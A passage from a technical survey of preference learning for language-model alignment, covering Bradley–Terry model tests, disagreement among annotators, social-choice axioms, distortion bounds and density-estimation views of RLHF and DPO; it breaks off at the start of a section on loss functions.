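Statisticians can formally test whether comparison data fit the Bradley–Terry model. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that when every pair among $n$ items has $k$ comparisons, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, so a test needs only a few comparisons per pair if there are many items.

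Xing applied a test of this kind to votes from Chatbot Arena, dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic part, which no scores can explain, made up 4.2 per cent of the squared log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, random variation in the votes would produce a share of 2.5 per cent on average, and a share at least as high as the observed one with probability 0.008. So the model is wrong for these data, but only slightly. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed frequencies, or about 0.0013 bits (0.0009 nats) after a rough correction for noise. The corrected loss is about sixty times smaller than the loss in the 0.7 cycle.

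The finding is somewhat fragile, because the probability rose to 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) tests groups of 5 to 21 models using data from the same leaderboard, and suggests that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models describe groups of about nine accurately.

Both studies compare language models by averaging over many prompts and voters, so they test whether a single strength can describe a chatbot. A reward model needs a single score to describe a response to a given prompt. Averaging over prompts could hide departures from a single-score model that exist for each prompt, or create them even when no individual prompt has any.

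Evidence about individual responses comes mainly from AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models on responses from two public datasets and reports that the 8-billion-parameter version showed intransitivity of 10.8 per cent in overall judgements and 8.5 per cent in judgements of instruction-following. If a judge always gives the same answer to the same question, any cycle in its answers means that no single score per response can represent its preferences. But if its answers vary, we should expect cycles even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. When the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the three pairs are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.778, independent single judgements form a cycle about 19 per cent of the time. A count of cycles is therefore hard to interpret without repeated judgements.

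The same difficulty applies to people, and overcoming it would take many judgements. In the ordered example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65, the sum of the log-odds is 0.63. Estimating that sum with a standard error half its size would take about 130 judgements of each pair, or about 400 for one triple of responses to one prompt. Wills and colleagues list a practical estimator of triangle-curl as future work.

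## What comparisons pooled from people who disagree can show

Most preference datasets pool labels from many annotators, and each record usually comes from one of them. One can describe this as sampling in two steps. The collector draws an annotator $i$ from a population, and the annotator then chooses between the two responses. If annotator $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\eta_i(x,y,y')$, the pooled records reveal only the average over annotators:

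$$\eta(x,y,y') = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\eta_i(x,y,y')\big].$$

A pooled probability of 0.6 mixes each annotator's own uncertainty with disagreement between annotators. To separate them, the collector has to ask the same people about the same pair again. Two answers from one person always agree if everyone's preference is firm, but they agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, if every annotator chooses $y$ 60 per cent of the time, independently each time. With a single label per pair, both populations produce the same distribution of labels.

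*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator followed. One public dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons in which annotators looked for the more helpful response with others in which they looked for the less harmful one.

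### Averaging over people can break the Bradley–Terry model

Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when every annotator satisfies it exactly. Suppose half the annotators have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent between all three. Annotators in the first group prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 0.881, and those in the second choose A half the time, so the pooled probability is 0.690. The same is true for B over C. For A over C, the first group's probability is $\sigma(4)$, or 0.982, and the pooled probability is 0.741. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two pooled values of 0.690 would imply 0.833 for A over C.

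The Bradley–Terry model fails on these pooled comparisons because it requires log-odds to add along a chain, so that the log-odds of preferring A to C equal those of A to B plus those of B to C, whereas pooling averages probabilities. If half the annotators are indifferent, no pooled probability can exceed 0.75, however far apart the other half's scores are.

If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 1.26, 0.63 and 0. These scores rank the responses correctly, but the probabilities they give are 0.65 for A over B and 0.78 for A over C. They also differ from the average of the annotators' own scores, which is 2, 1 and 0. If each record showed which half its annotator belonged to, the developer could fit a separate set of scores to each half, and both sets would be exactly right. The developer would still have to decide how to use the two conflicting sets.

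### Majority cycles

Disagreement can also produce pooled preferences that no single ranking can represent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, although no individual has cyclic preferences. The cycle can also occur when annotators choose probabilistically. If each group has Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0 for its top, middle and bottom responses, the pooled probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A are each about 0.59.

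Dong and colleagues study populations of this kind, in which each annotator has their own Bradley–Terry scores. They split the excess loss into two parts, one of which is the misfit between the scores and the visible preferences, which they call the agreement cost.

The proof of their lower bound on the agreement cost begins with a triple of responses whose log-odds sum to $C$. Since score differences sum to zero around the triple, the three errors in the log-odds must sum to $C$, and their squares must sum to at least $C^2/3$. The curvature of the logistic loss then converts squared errors into a loss. If the model's predictions are no more extreme than the true probabilities, the result is

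$$\text{agreement cost} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\, C^2\big],$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the triple's three visible preference probabilities. For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, $\kappa$ is 2/9 and $C$ is 3 log 2, or 2.08. With responses drawn uniformly and independently, as in the earlier 0.7 cycle, the bound is about 0.012 nats and the true cost is about 0.038.

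Their theorem supports the claimed tradeoff between lost information and agreement cost only for lower bounds on the two. The agreement cost itself can fall as a representation becomes richer, because merging responses averages probabilities just as pooling annotators does. For example, suppose a coarse representation merges two equally common responses with scores of 4 and 0, and two other responses score 0 and −2. The merged pair is preferred to the response scoring 0 with probability 0.741, and that response is preferred to the one scoring −2 with probability 0.881. Given these probabilities, the Bradley–Terry model would require the pair to be preferred to the response scoring −2 with probability 0.955, but the actual probability is 0.939. A representation that distinguishes all four responses removes the misfit.

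Their experiments, with both simulated annotators and real preferences, show the claimed pattern. As the representation gained dimensions, the loss from discarded information fell and the agreement cost rose. However, the method limits what one can conclude about training. The DPO experiments kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied scores over responses that the representation did not distinguish. Averaging pulls bad scores closer together, so a coarse representation can look better only because it hides errors in the policy.

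Recording who gave each label would remove the problem, because scores could then depend on the annotator as well as the response. In the population that Dong and colleagues assume, such scores can fit every preference. A different aggregation rule can also produce a ranking when the pooled preferences form a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that discards the narrowest majority in such a cycle. If the majority for A over B is the narrowest, the resulting ranking is B, C, A. Any ranking of a cycle must contradict some majority, and when the three groups are equal in size, Ranked Pairs also needs a way to break ties.

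### Fitted scores follow the Borda count

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, can describe what reward models already do. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts, assuming that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the score function can take any values.

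As in Xing's example, the reason is that the best fit matches each response's average win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual win rates. If some pairs are more common than others, the best fit still matches each response's overall win rate, but the responses have faced different opponents, so their order may change.

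The Borda count does not measure how much a preference matters to the person who holds it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20 per cent gain ten. Showing it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but users prefer to see it in only 20 per cent of comparisons.

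Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method of learning from such comparisons will put responses in the wrong order of average benefit for some population, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. They also show that the fitted scores give the right order if each annotator's deviation from the average benefit varies independently from response to response, with the same distribution for each. This condition may hold for careless judgements, but it doesn't hold for groups with different needs, such as low-income students, whom the grant information affects differently than other responses do.

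Borda counts also reward misreporting. An annotator who wants A to beat its close rival B can help A by claiming to prefer even a poor response over B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to learn a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide distribution signals hidden context. In one version each score is Gaussian, with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and the model predicts that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

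$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{v(y)+v(y')}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. They tested this version and one with a categorical distribution on Anthropic's mixed dataset without telling the models which instructions the annotators had followed. In the Gaussian version, differences between responses explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89 per cent on the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data alone. The method had detected that the mixed labels followed conflicting criteria.

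They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. The categorical version did so for 32 per cent, but for only 13 per cent when they judged each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its score distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66 per cent, against 68 for the ordinary model. The gain came from this cautious scoring, which suits cases where the hidden disagreement is about harm. It would not help the low-income students, because caution would count against information that most users dislike.

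The distributions also depend on the assumed form. The Gaussian version predicts the same probabilities if one doubles every mean and standard deviation, so one cannot infer the absolute size of the disagreement from the comparisons.

### When a fitted reward contradicts everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask whether fitted rewards meet two standard requirements for voting rules. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted reward to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can produce it.

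Ge and colleagues study a setting called linear social choice, where the reward must be a weighted sum of known features of each response. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model on a fixed representation. Each annotator also ranks the responses by a weighted sum of these features, but with their own weights. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting such a reward with the logistic loss, the hinge loss or any other loss in a broad convex class violates both requirements for some population of annotators.

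Their construction gives each response two features. Response A has features (2, 1), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 0). Each has a near copy. A′ and B′ have 0.01 less of the first feature than A and B, and C′ has features (−0.01, 0.005). Suppose 60 per cent of annotators give the features weights of 1 and 4, and 40 per cent give them weights of −1 and 0. Both groups value C′ 0.01 more than C, so everyone prefers C′ to C.

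- The large differences between A, B and C dominate the loss. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and C, B wins 50 per cent and C wins 40 per cent, so the best scores are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.
- Only weights of about 0.27 and 0 produce those scores from the features.
- With those weights, C′ loses about 0.003 for its first feature and gains almost nothing for its second. The reward ranks C above C′, against the preference of every annotator.

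The violation is tiny in this example, and the theorem doesn't establish how often violations occur in practice. More complete data would not prevent them, since Ge and colleagues already assume that every annotator supplies a full ranking. Pareto optimality fails here only because the reward is restricted. When scores can take any values and all pairs are equally common, the scores follow the Borda count, and a response that everyone prefers to another always has a higher Borda count. The Borda count can still contradict majorities, as in Xing's example.

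A different aggregation rule, from Ge and colleagues, fixes both failures. It uses each response's Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top, at each place choosing the response with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights can put there while respecting all unanimous preferences. It can be computed in polynomial time from the majority preference in each pair and the unanimous preferences, which a collector can estimate from samples without asking anyone for a full ranking. However, the rule determines only an order, whereas RLHF also uses the size of reward differences to decide how far to move from the reference policy.

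A less drastic change may be enough. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Dong et al., 2026) reports obtaining both properties by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model and studies what is lost by imposing the requirements.

### How much average benefit is lost

A method that can't find the response with the highest average utility may still come close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method achieves only half the average utility that a permitted policy could.

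In one model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u(y)-u(y')))$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how reliably choices follow utilities. With $\gamma = 5$, a user chooses a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 with probability 0.993.

An example with two responses shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let $\gamma = 5$, and suppose 31.9 per cent of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 68.1 per cent value A at 0 and B at 0.2. The many weak preferences for B cancel the fewer strong preferences for A, so the pooled probability of preferring A is 0.5. The average utilities are 0.319 for A and 0.136 for B. Swapping A and B in every user's preferences leaves the pooled probability at 0.5 but makes B the better response. With one comparison per user, no method can distinguish the two populations. Choosing A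 or B with equal probability gives an average utility of 0.228 in both, for a distortion of 1.4, and any other choice does worse in one of them.

By a similar argument with more responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\gamma}+1}{e^{\gamma}-1}.$$

This is about 1.08 for $\gamma = 1$, 2.53 for $\gamma = 5$ and 5.00 for $\gamma = 10$. As choices become more reliable, we can infer less from them about how strong a preference is.

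Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, attains this limit when data are unlimited. The proof replaces the curved logistic function with straight lines. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$2\sigma(\gamma(u-v)) - 1 \;\le\; 2\gamma\left(\frac{u}{4} - c\,v\right), \qquad c = \frac{\sigma(\gamma)-\tfrac12}{\gamma}.$$

The left side is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Here $u$ is a user's utility from the learned policy and $v$ is the same user's utility from the best policy. The learned policy wins at least as often as it loses, so the left side, averaged over users and responses, is at least zero, and the right side's average must be too. The learned policy's average utility is therefore at least $4c$ times the best policy's, which gives the limit of $1/(4c)$ above.

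RLHF has no such protection, because the response with the highest Borda count can lose to another response head to head. Without a constraint on distance from the reference policy, its distortion is at least about $\gamma$ for large $\gamma$, roughly twice the optimal distortion. With a fixed limit on KL divergence from the reference, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\gamma$. It can even be unbounded for a fixed $\gamma$ if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently. The same bounds hold for DPO, since the analysis allows the policy to be any distribution.

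These are worst cases, and they depend on $\gamma$, which is hard to measure for real annotators. When $\gamma$ is small, the curve is nearly straight over the range of possible utilities, so pooled comparisons reveal average utilities almost exactly.

More information per user can reduce the lower bound, but only if the method uses it. Many repeated comparisons from one user would reveal that user's utilities up to a constant. Yet Gölz and colleagues show that even with two or more comparisons per user, the same lower bound applies to every rule that meets a mild voting requirement, roughly that it should avoid a response that loses to every other response. RLHF and Nash learning both meet this requirement.

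Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead use information a chatbot provider may already have about its users, such as their settings or custom instructions. Suppose half of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half the reverse. Any policy that is the same for everyone gives an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that depends on the user's group can give each group its favourite and reach 1.

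Their algorithm learns one policy that takes account of group membership, even when groups overlap, and it needs only one comparison per user. With enough data, the policy meets the distortion limit of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, and its distortion for a group approaches 1 when the group's members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to produce. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the original limit still applies.

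In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the algorithm's mean distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the test confirms that the algorithm works when users choose as the theory assumes. A second test, on answers to a question, used ratings that a language model generated. Neither test shows how well the groups a provider can identify would predict what people want from a chatbot.

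## Comparisons as evidence about a probability density

Density estimation starts from samples of the target distribution, whereas comparison data contain responses from other models and judgements about which response is preferred. These judgements are evidence about the target distribution only if annotators' preferences depend in some known way on how probable each response is under it. Several papers assume such a link, and what can be inferred from the comparisons depends heavily on its form.

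### Choosing in proportion to a density

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over responses and chooses between two responses in proportion to it:

$$\eta(y,y') = \frac{p^*(y)}{p^*(y)+p^*(y')}.$$

This is Luce's choice rule with the strengths read as probabilities. In the running example, A, B and C have strengths of 3.5, 2.33 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.512, 0.341 and 0.146.

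The rule is also the Bradley–Terry model with $\log p^*$ as the score. If the data are unlimited and every pair can occur, the fitted reward therefore equals $\log p^*(y)$ plus a constant. Exponentiating and normalising the reward gives the annotator's density.

Dumoulin and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which the responses are numbers between −10 and 10. The implicit density $p^*$ has a narrow peak around −2.5 with 40 per cent of the probability and a wider one around 2.5 with the other 60 per cent. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly from the whole range, simulated a choice for each pair, and trained a small network as the reward. The normalised exponential of this reward closely matched both peaks, although none of the pairs were drawn from $p^*$.

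A separate reward model isn't necessary. If the reward is $\log\pi(y)$, where $\pi$ is a policy whose probabilities sum to one, minimising the same loss gives $\pi = p^*$ directly.

Comparisons alone can't show whether the annotator has such a density, because for a finite set of responses, exponentiating and normalising any Bradley–Terry scores produces a density that satisfies the rule. Comparisons could therefore rule out the density interpretation only by ruling out the Bradley–Terry model itself. The interpretation does add a goal for the policy, which is to match $p^*$. A policy that maximises reward would always produce A, while one that matches $p^*$ would produce A about half the time.

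### When the annotator's rule is assumed wrongly

The same preferences imply a different density if annotators follow a different rule. For example, if annotators judged only how much a response improves on the fluency of the reference policy, their log-odds would equal $\beta$ times the difference in $\log(p^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 1$ and reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the preferences among A, B and C would then imply target probabilities of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, which DPO recovers exactly.

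If annotators follow the Luce choice rule instead, the target is 0.512, 0.341 and 0.146, but DPO still returns 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. In general, DPO converges to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$, which Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed in simulations with three values of $\beta$. Whether DPO has found the annotator's density depends on an assumption about how annotators choose, which cannot be tested using the comparisons.

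Text raises a further problem, because longer sequences have lower probabilities. Suppose a target produces one particular short answer 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise produces one of 9,900 equally likely long answers. The target almost always produces a long answer, but each one has a probability of only 0.0001, so an annotator who follows the Luce choice rule prefers the short answer to any given long one 99 per cent of the time.

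Dumoulin and colleagues found this effect in a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they used the model as a simulated annotator under the Luce choice rule, it chose sentences of at most 20 tokens over sentences of at least 30 in 97 per cent of comparisons. This fell to 5 per cent when they raised each probability to the power of one over the sentence's length. They point out that real annotators slightly prefer longer responses, so the uncorrected rule describes people poorly if $p^*$ resembles an ordinary language model.

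The rule can also fail when the data combine judgements from several annotators. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot. Suppose the first person's density for iced, lukewarm and hot coffee is in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1, and the second person's ratio is the reverse. If each supplies half the judgements, the pooled preference is exactly even for all three pairs, because their opposite preferences cancel out. The fitted density therefore gives lukewarm coffee a probability of one third, although each person's density gives it only 9 per cent.

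In a text version of this experiment, two simulated annotators judged $2^{15}$ pairs of sentences. One annotator was a language model trained on short sentences, and the other was trained on long ones. A model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. Dumoulin and colleagues then simulated a single annotator whose density was the average of the first two annotators', and the model trained on that annotator's choices wrote mostly short and long sentences, as it should. In the one-dimensional simulation, they separated the two annotators without knowing who made each choice. However, they had to specify the number of groups in advance, and the method failed on text.

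The text experiment also shows that changing a model's behaviour takes much less data than estimating a density. Sentences could have up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so the 32,768 comparisons covered a negligible share of the possible sentences, but they were enough to change the length of the model's output.

### Alignment as distribution learning

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes the density the explicit goal of training. It posits a target language model $\pi^*$ and assumes that

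$$\eta(x,y,y') = \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^{\gamma}}{\pi^*(y\mid x)^{\gamma}+\pi^*(y'\mid x)^{\gamma}}$$

for some positive constant $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the Luce choice rule. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the preferences among A, B and C imply target probabilities of 0.655, 0.291 and 0.054. Every value of $\gamma$ has a target that fits the same comparisons equally well, so the developer has to choose it.

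Three training objectives follow from this assumption.

- *Preference maximum likelihood* minimises $-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\big)$, averaged over the comparisons. This is DPO's loss without the reference probabilities.
- *Preference distillation* first fits a reward model, then trains the policy to predict the same preference probabilities. If the reward model predicts 0.6 for a pair, the policy aims for 0.6, whereas the annotator's label would have been simply 0 or 1.
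- *Reverse KL* minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Under the assumption, $\log\pi^*$ equals the reward divided by $\gamma$, up to a constant, so this is the same as maximising the average reward plus $\gamma$ times the entropy of the policy.

In practice each objective also includes a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy. The third objective, reverse KL, is then the RLHF objective plus an entropy term, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. Without that term, RLHF generally cannot converge to $\pi^*$. If $\beta$ is fixed, the policy still depends on the reference however much data there is, and if $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the policy ends up producing only the highest-reward response. In a toy simulation, RLHF's distance from $\pi^*$ levelled off above zero even with the best $\beta$ for each sample size, while the distance for reverse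 KL kept falling. These results count against RLHF only if one accepts $\pi^*$ as the goal.

For preference maximum likelihood and preference distillation, the paper proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big) \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, which must be finite. The class has to contain $\pi^*$. The constant $C$ measures how well accuracy on the compared responses carries over to the responses that $\pi^*$ produces. The theorem also requires every policy's log-probabilities to stay within a fixed distance $R$ of their average, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant that grows exponentially with $R$. The log-probabilities of two paragraphs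 can easily differ by 50, and $e^{50}$ is about $5\times10^{21}$. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks with more data, but doesn't give a useful estimate of the error for a language model.

In the bound for reverse KL, $C$ multiplies only the part of the error that comes from the reward model. If reward models form a simpler class than policies, this bound is smaller, and *Beyond RLHF* offers that as an explanation for why RLHF usually outperforms DPO. But a method with a smaller upper bound doesn't necessarily have a smaller error.

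The paper tests the objectives on summarisation with Pythia 6.9B, a small open language model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones and preferred the model's summary this often:

| Objective | Win rate | Closest existing method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | 59.0% | DPO | 55.6% |
| Preference distillation | 83.9% | REBEL, which fits reward differences with a squared loss | 82.5% |
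| Reverse KL | 84.0% | RLHF | 82.0% |

The gains are modest, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.0 points over three runs. The comparison with DPO is also uneven, because preference maximum likelihood computed its KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy, whereas DPO used only stored data. The objectives seem practical, but these results don't test convergence to $\pi^*$, which is unknown for summaries.

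### Recovering a density from the winners

*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) studies how a statistician can express an expert's beliefs about some quantity as a probability density. The beliefs might be about which settings of a learning algorithm will work well, for example. The expert sees pairs of points drawn from a known sampling distribution and says which point in each pair is more plausible.

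One could fit a density to the chosen points alone, as maximum likelihood on preferred responses does, but this would estimate the density of winners, $p_w$, rather than the expert's density $p$. Mikkola and colleagues derive the exact relation between the two. Let $q(x,x') = \sigma\big((\log p(x)-\log p(x'))/s\big)$ be the probability that $x$ beats $x'$, where $s$ is the level of noise in the expert's choices. If the points are drawn uniformly, $p_w(x)$ is proportional to $\int q(x,x')\,dx'$. Differentiating $q$ produces a factor of $q(1-q)/s$, and it follows that

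$$\nabla\log p(x) = \tau(x)\,\nabla\log p_w(x), \qquad \tau(x) = s\,\frac{\int q(x,x')\,dx'}{\int q(x,x')\,\big(1-q(x,x')\big)\,dx'}.$$

The gradient of a log density is also called a score, which explains the paper's title, but this score is unrelated to the score of a response. Under the relation, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Suppose $s = 1$ and a point beats every opponent with the same probability. Then $\tau$ is 2 if that probability is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. The density of winners is therefore flatter than the expert's, especially near the peaks, where a point already wins so often that a higher density can add few wins.

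To use this relation, Mikkola and colleagues train a diffusion model on the winners and losers. Such a model generates samples by following an estimated gradient. They estimate $\tau$ from a fitted preference model and multiply the gradient by it. They tested the method on eight artificial densities with 2 to 16 dimensions, using 1,000 simulated comparisons per dimension, and measured error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one density into the other. For a density shaped like two crescents, the error was 0.44, compared with 1.29 for an earlier method from the same group. For a 16-dimensional Gaussian, the improvement was smaller, from 5.50 with the earlier method to 5.00. On a 10-dimensional mixture, a single constant for $\tau$ worked better than estimating it at every point.

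In another test, the language model Claude 3 Haiku took the place of the expert and answered 220 questions about houses in California. The recovered density resembled real housing data for some features, such as the average number of rooms. This is indirect support, because the model's beliefs are unknown.

The method needs the correct form and level of noise, for the same reason that $\gamma$ has to be chosen in *Beyond RLHF*. Mikkola and colleagues also warn that sharp estimates become nearly impossible when the expert's density occupies a small part of the space the pairs are drawn from.

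### What preferences add to samples from the target

In *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) study how much preferences help when samples from the target distribution are also available. Each observation is a pair of independent draws from this distribution, which has an unknown parameter, plus a label marking the draw with the higher density.

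For a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, the higher-density draw in each pair is the one closer to the mean. A noiseless label therefore shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. After $n$ pairs, the mean must lie between the nearest midpoint below it and the nearest one above it. With 1,000 pairs, this interval has an expected width of about 0.0035, whereas the average of the 2,000 draws has a standard error of 0.022. The interval shrinks as $1/n$, but the standard error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

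Noisy labels help much less. A pair whose midpoint is close to the mean would locate the mean most precisely, but its two draws have nearly equal densities, so the label is almost random. If choices follow the logistic function of the difference in log density, the error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and the labels add only about 17 per cent to the information in each pair of Gaussian draws. In the simulations, which used up to 10,000 pairs, the estimator that used noisy labels did worse than the one that ignored them.

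To reach the faster $1/n$ rate with noise-free labels, an estimator has to rule out every parameter value that contradicts a label. Fitting the labels with the logistic loss doesn't achieve this rate. Jourdan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that also shrinks as $1/n$, so no estimator can improve on this rate in general. In 20 dimensions with few pairs, choosing arbitrarily among the remaining parameter values did badly, and choosing the one with the highest likelihood worked better.

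The $1/n$ rate in *Beyond RLHF* is slower than this one because it applies to KL divergence, not to the error in a parameter. For Gaussians with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared error in the mean, so an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the mean gives a KL divergence of order $1/n$, and an error of order $1/n$ gives a KL divergence of order $1/n^2$.

The faster rate also requires that changing the parameter in any direction changes some preferences. An exponential distribution fails this condition because the smaller of two draws has the higher density whatever the rate parameter, so preference labels carry no information about it. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, show that labelling single draws as good or bad can still work. For example, suppose a draw is good if its density exceeds 0.5. Draws below 0.693 are then good whether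 the rate parameter is 1 or 2, but the average of the good draws and bad draws together distinguishes the two cases, since it is near 1 in the first and near 0.5 in the second. They also give an example in which preferences are more informative than quality labels.

Applying these results to language models is difficult. The results assume that the compared samples come from the target distribution. Samples in stored comparisons don't, and Jourdan and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for such data. They present their setting as the limit of a process in which a model trains repeatedly on judgements of its own output until it reaches the target. Text is also discrete. Noise-free preferences among three texts can rank them by probability, but once the ranking is known, further labels would not narrow down the probabilities themselves. Jourdan and colleagues leave the discrete case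 open.

### Does being preferred mean being more probable?

All these approaches assume that preference increases with probability under the target, or with probability relative to a reference policy. Suppose a user asks why there are two high tides a day. The current model gives an adequate stock explanation 99 per cent of the time and an excellent one, with a memorable analogy, 1 per cent of the time. Annotators prefer the excellent explanation in 90 per cent of comparisons. If these are the only two responses, the papers' assumptions lead to very different targets:

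| Assumption | Excellent | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Luce choice rule (Dumoulin and colleagues) | 90% | 10% |
| Judgements relative to the current model, $\beta = 1$ (Dumoulin and colleagues) | 8% | 92% |
| Exponent $\gamma = 0.5$ (*Beyond RLHF*) | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Noise level $s = 0.78$, as in the simulations of Mikkola and colleagues | 85% | 15% |
| Responses are themselves draws from the target, with noisy labels (Jourdan and colleagues) | 1.9% | 98.1% |

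In the last row, the estimate depends mostly on the draws because only about 2 per cent of pairs contain both explanations. The fitted model predicts that annotators will prefer the excellent explanation 1.9 per cent of the time, but they actually prefer it 90 per cent of the time. Only this approach could reveal the conflict between frequency and preference, because it treats the responses themselves as evidence about the target.

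Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the target represents. In *Beyond RLHF*, the target is the ideal model, which by assumption gives preferred responses a higher probability. This is a choice about how the policy should behave, so no data could refute it. If the target is an expert's beliefs, the assumption is plausible because the expert is asked which option is more plausible. But if the target is the distribution of explanations that good teachers give, the assumption is an empirical claim and could easily be false. Teachers may usually give the stock explanation even though most people, including the teachers, would prefer the analogy.

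Even for an ideal model, the assumption makes the target depend on how many ways there are to word an answer. Suppose the excellent explanation has 100 equally good wordings, and annotators prefer each to the stock explanation's single wording 90 per cent of the time. Under the Luce choice rule, each wording is nine times as probable as the stock explanation, so the target produces the excellent explanation 99.9 per cent of the time. If the excellent explanation had only one wording, the target would produce it 90 per cent of the time, even though the annotators' view of the two explanations would be the same.

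The log density-ratio score discussed earlier can be high for a good response even if that response is rare. In the tides example with two responses, the excellent explanation makes up about 1.8 per cent of winners and 0.2 per cent of losers, so it gets a high score despite being rare in both groups. The score doesn't determine how often a policy should produce that explanation.

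## Which loss to minimise, and what each loss estimates

The expected logistic loss is lowest when the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference. Other losses are lowest at a different value, so changing the loss changes what the scores mean. The loss also affects how far a trained policy moves from its reference, which is a main reason researchers have proposed alternatives to DPO's loss.

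### Proper losses and links

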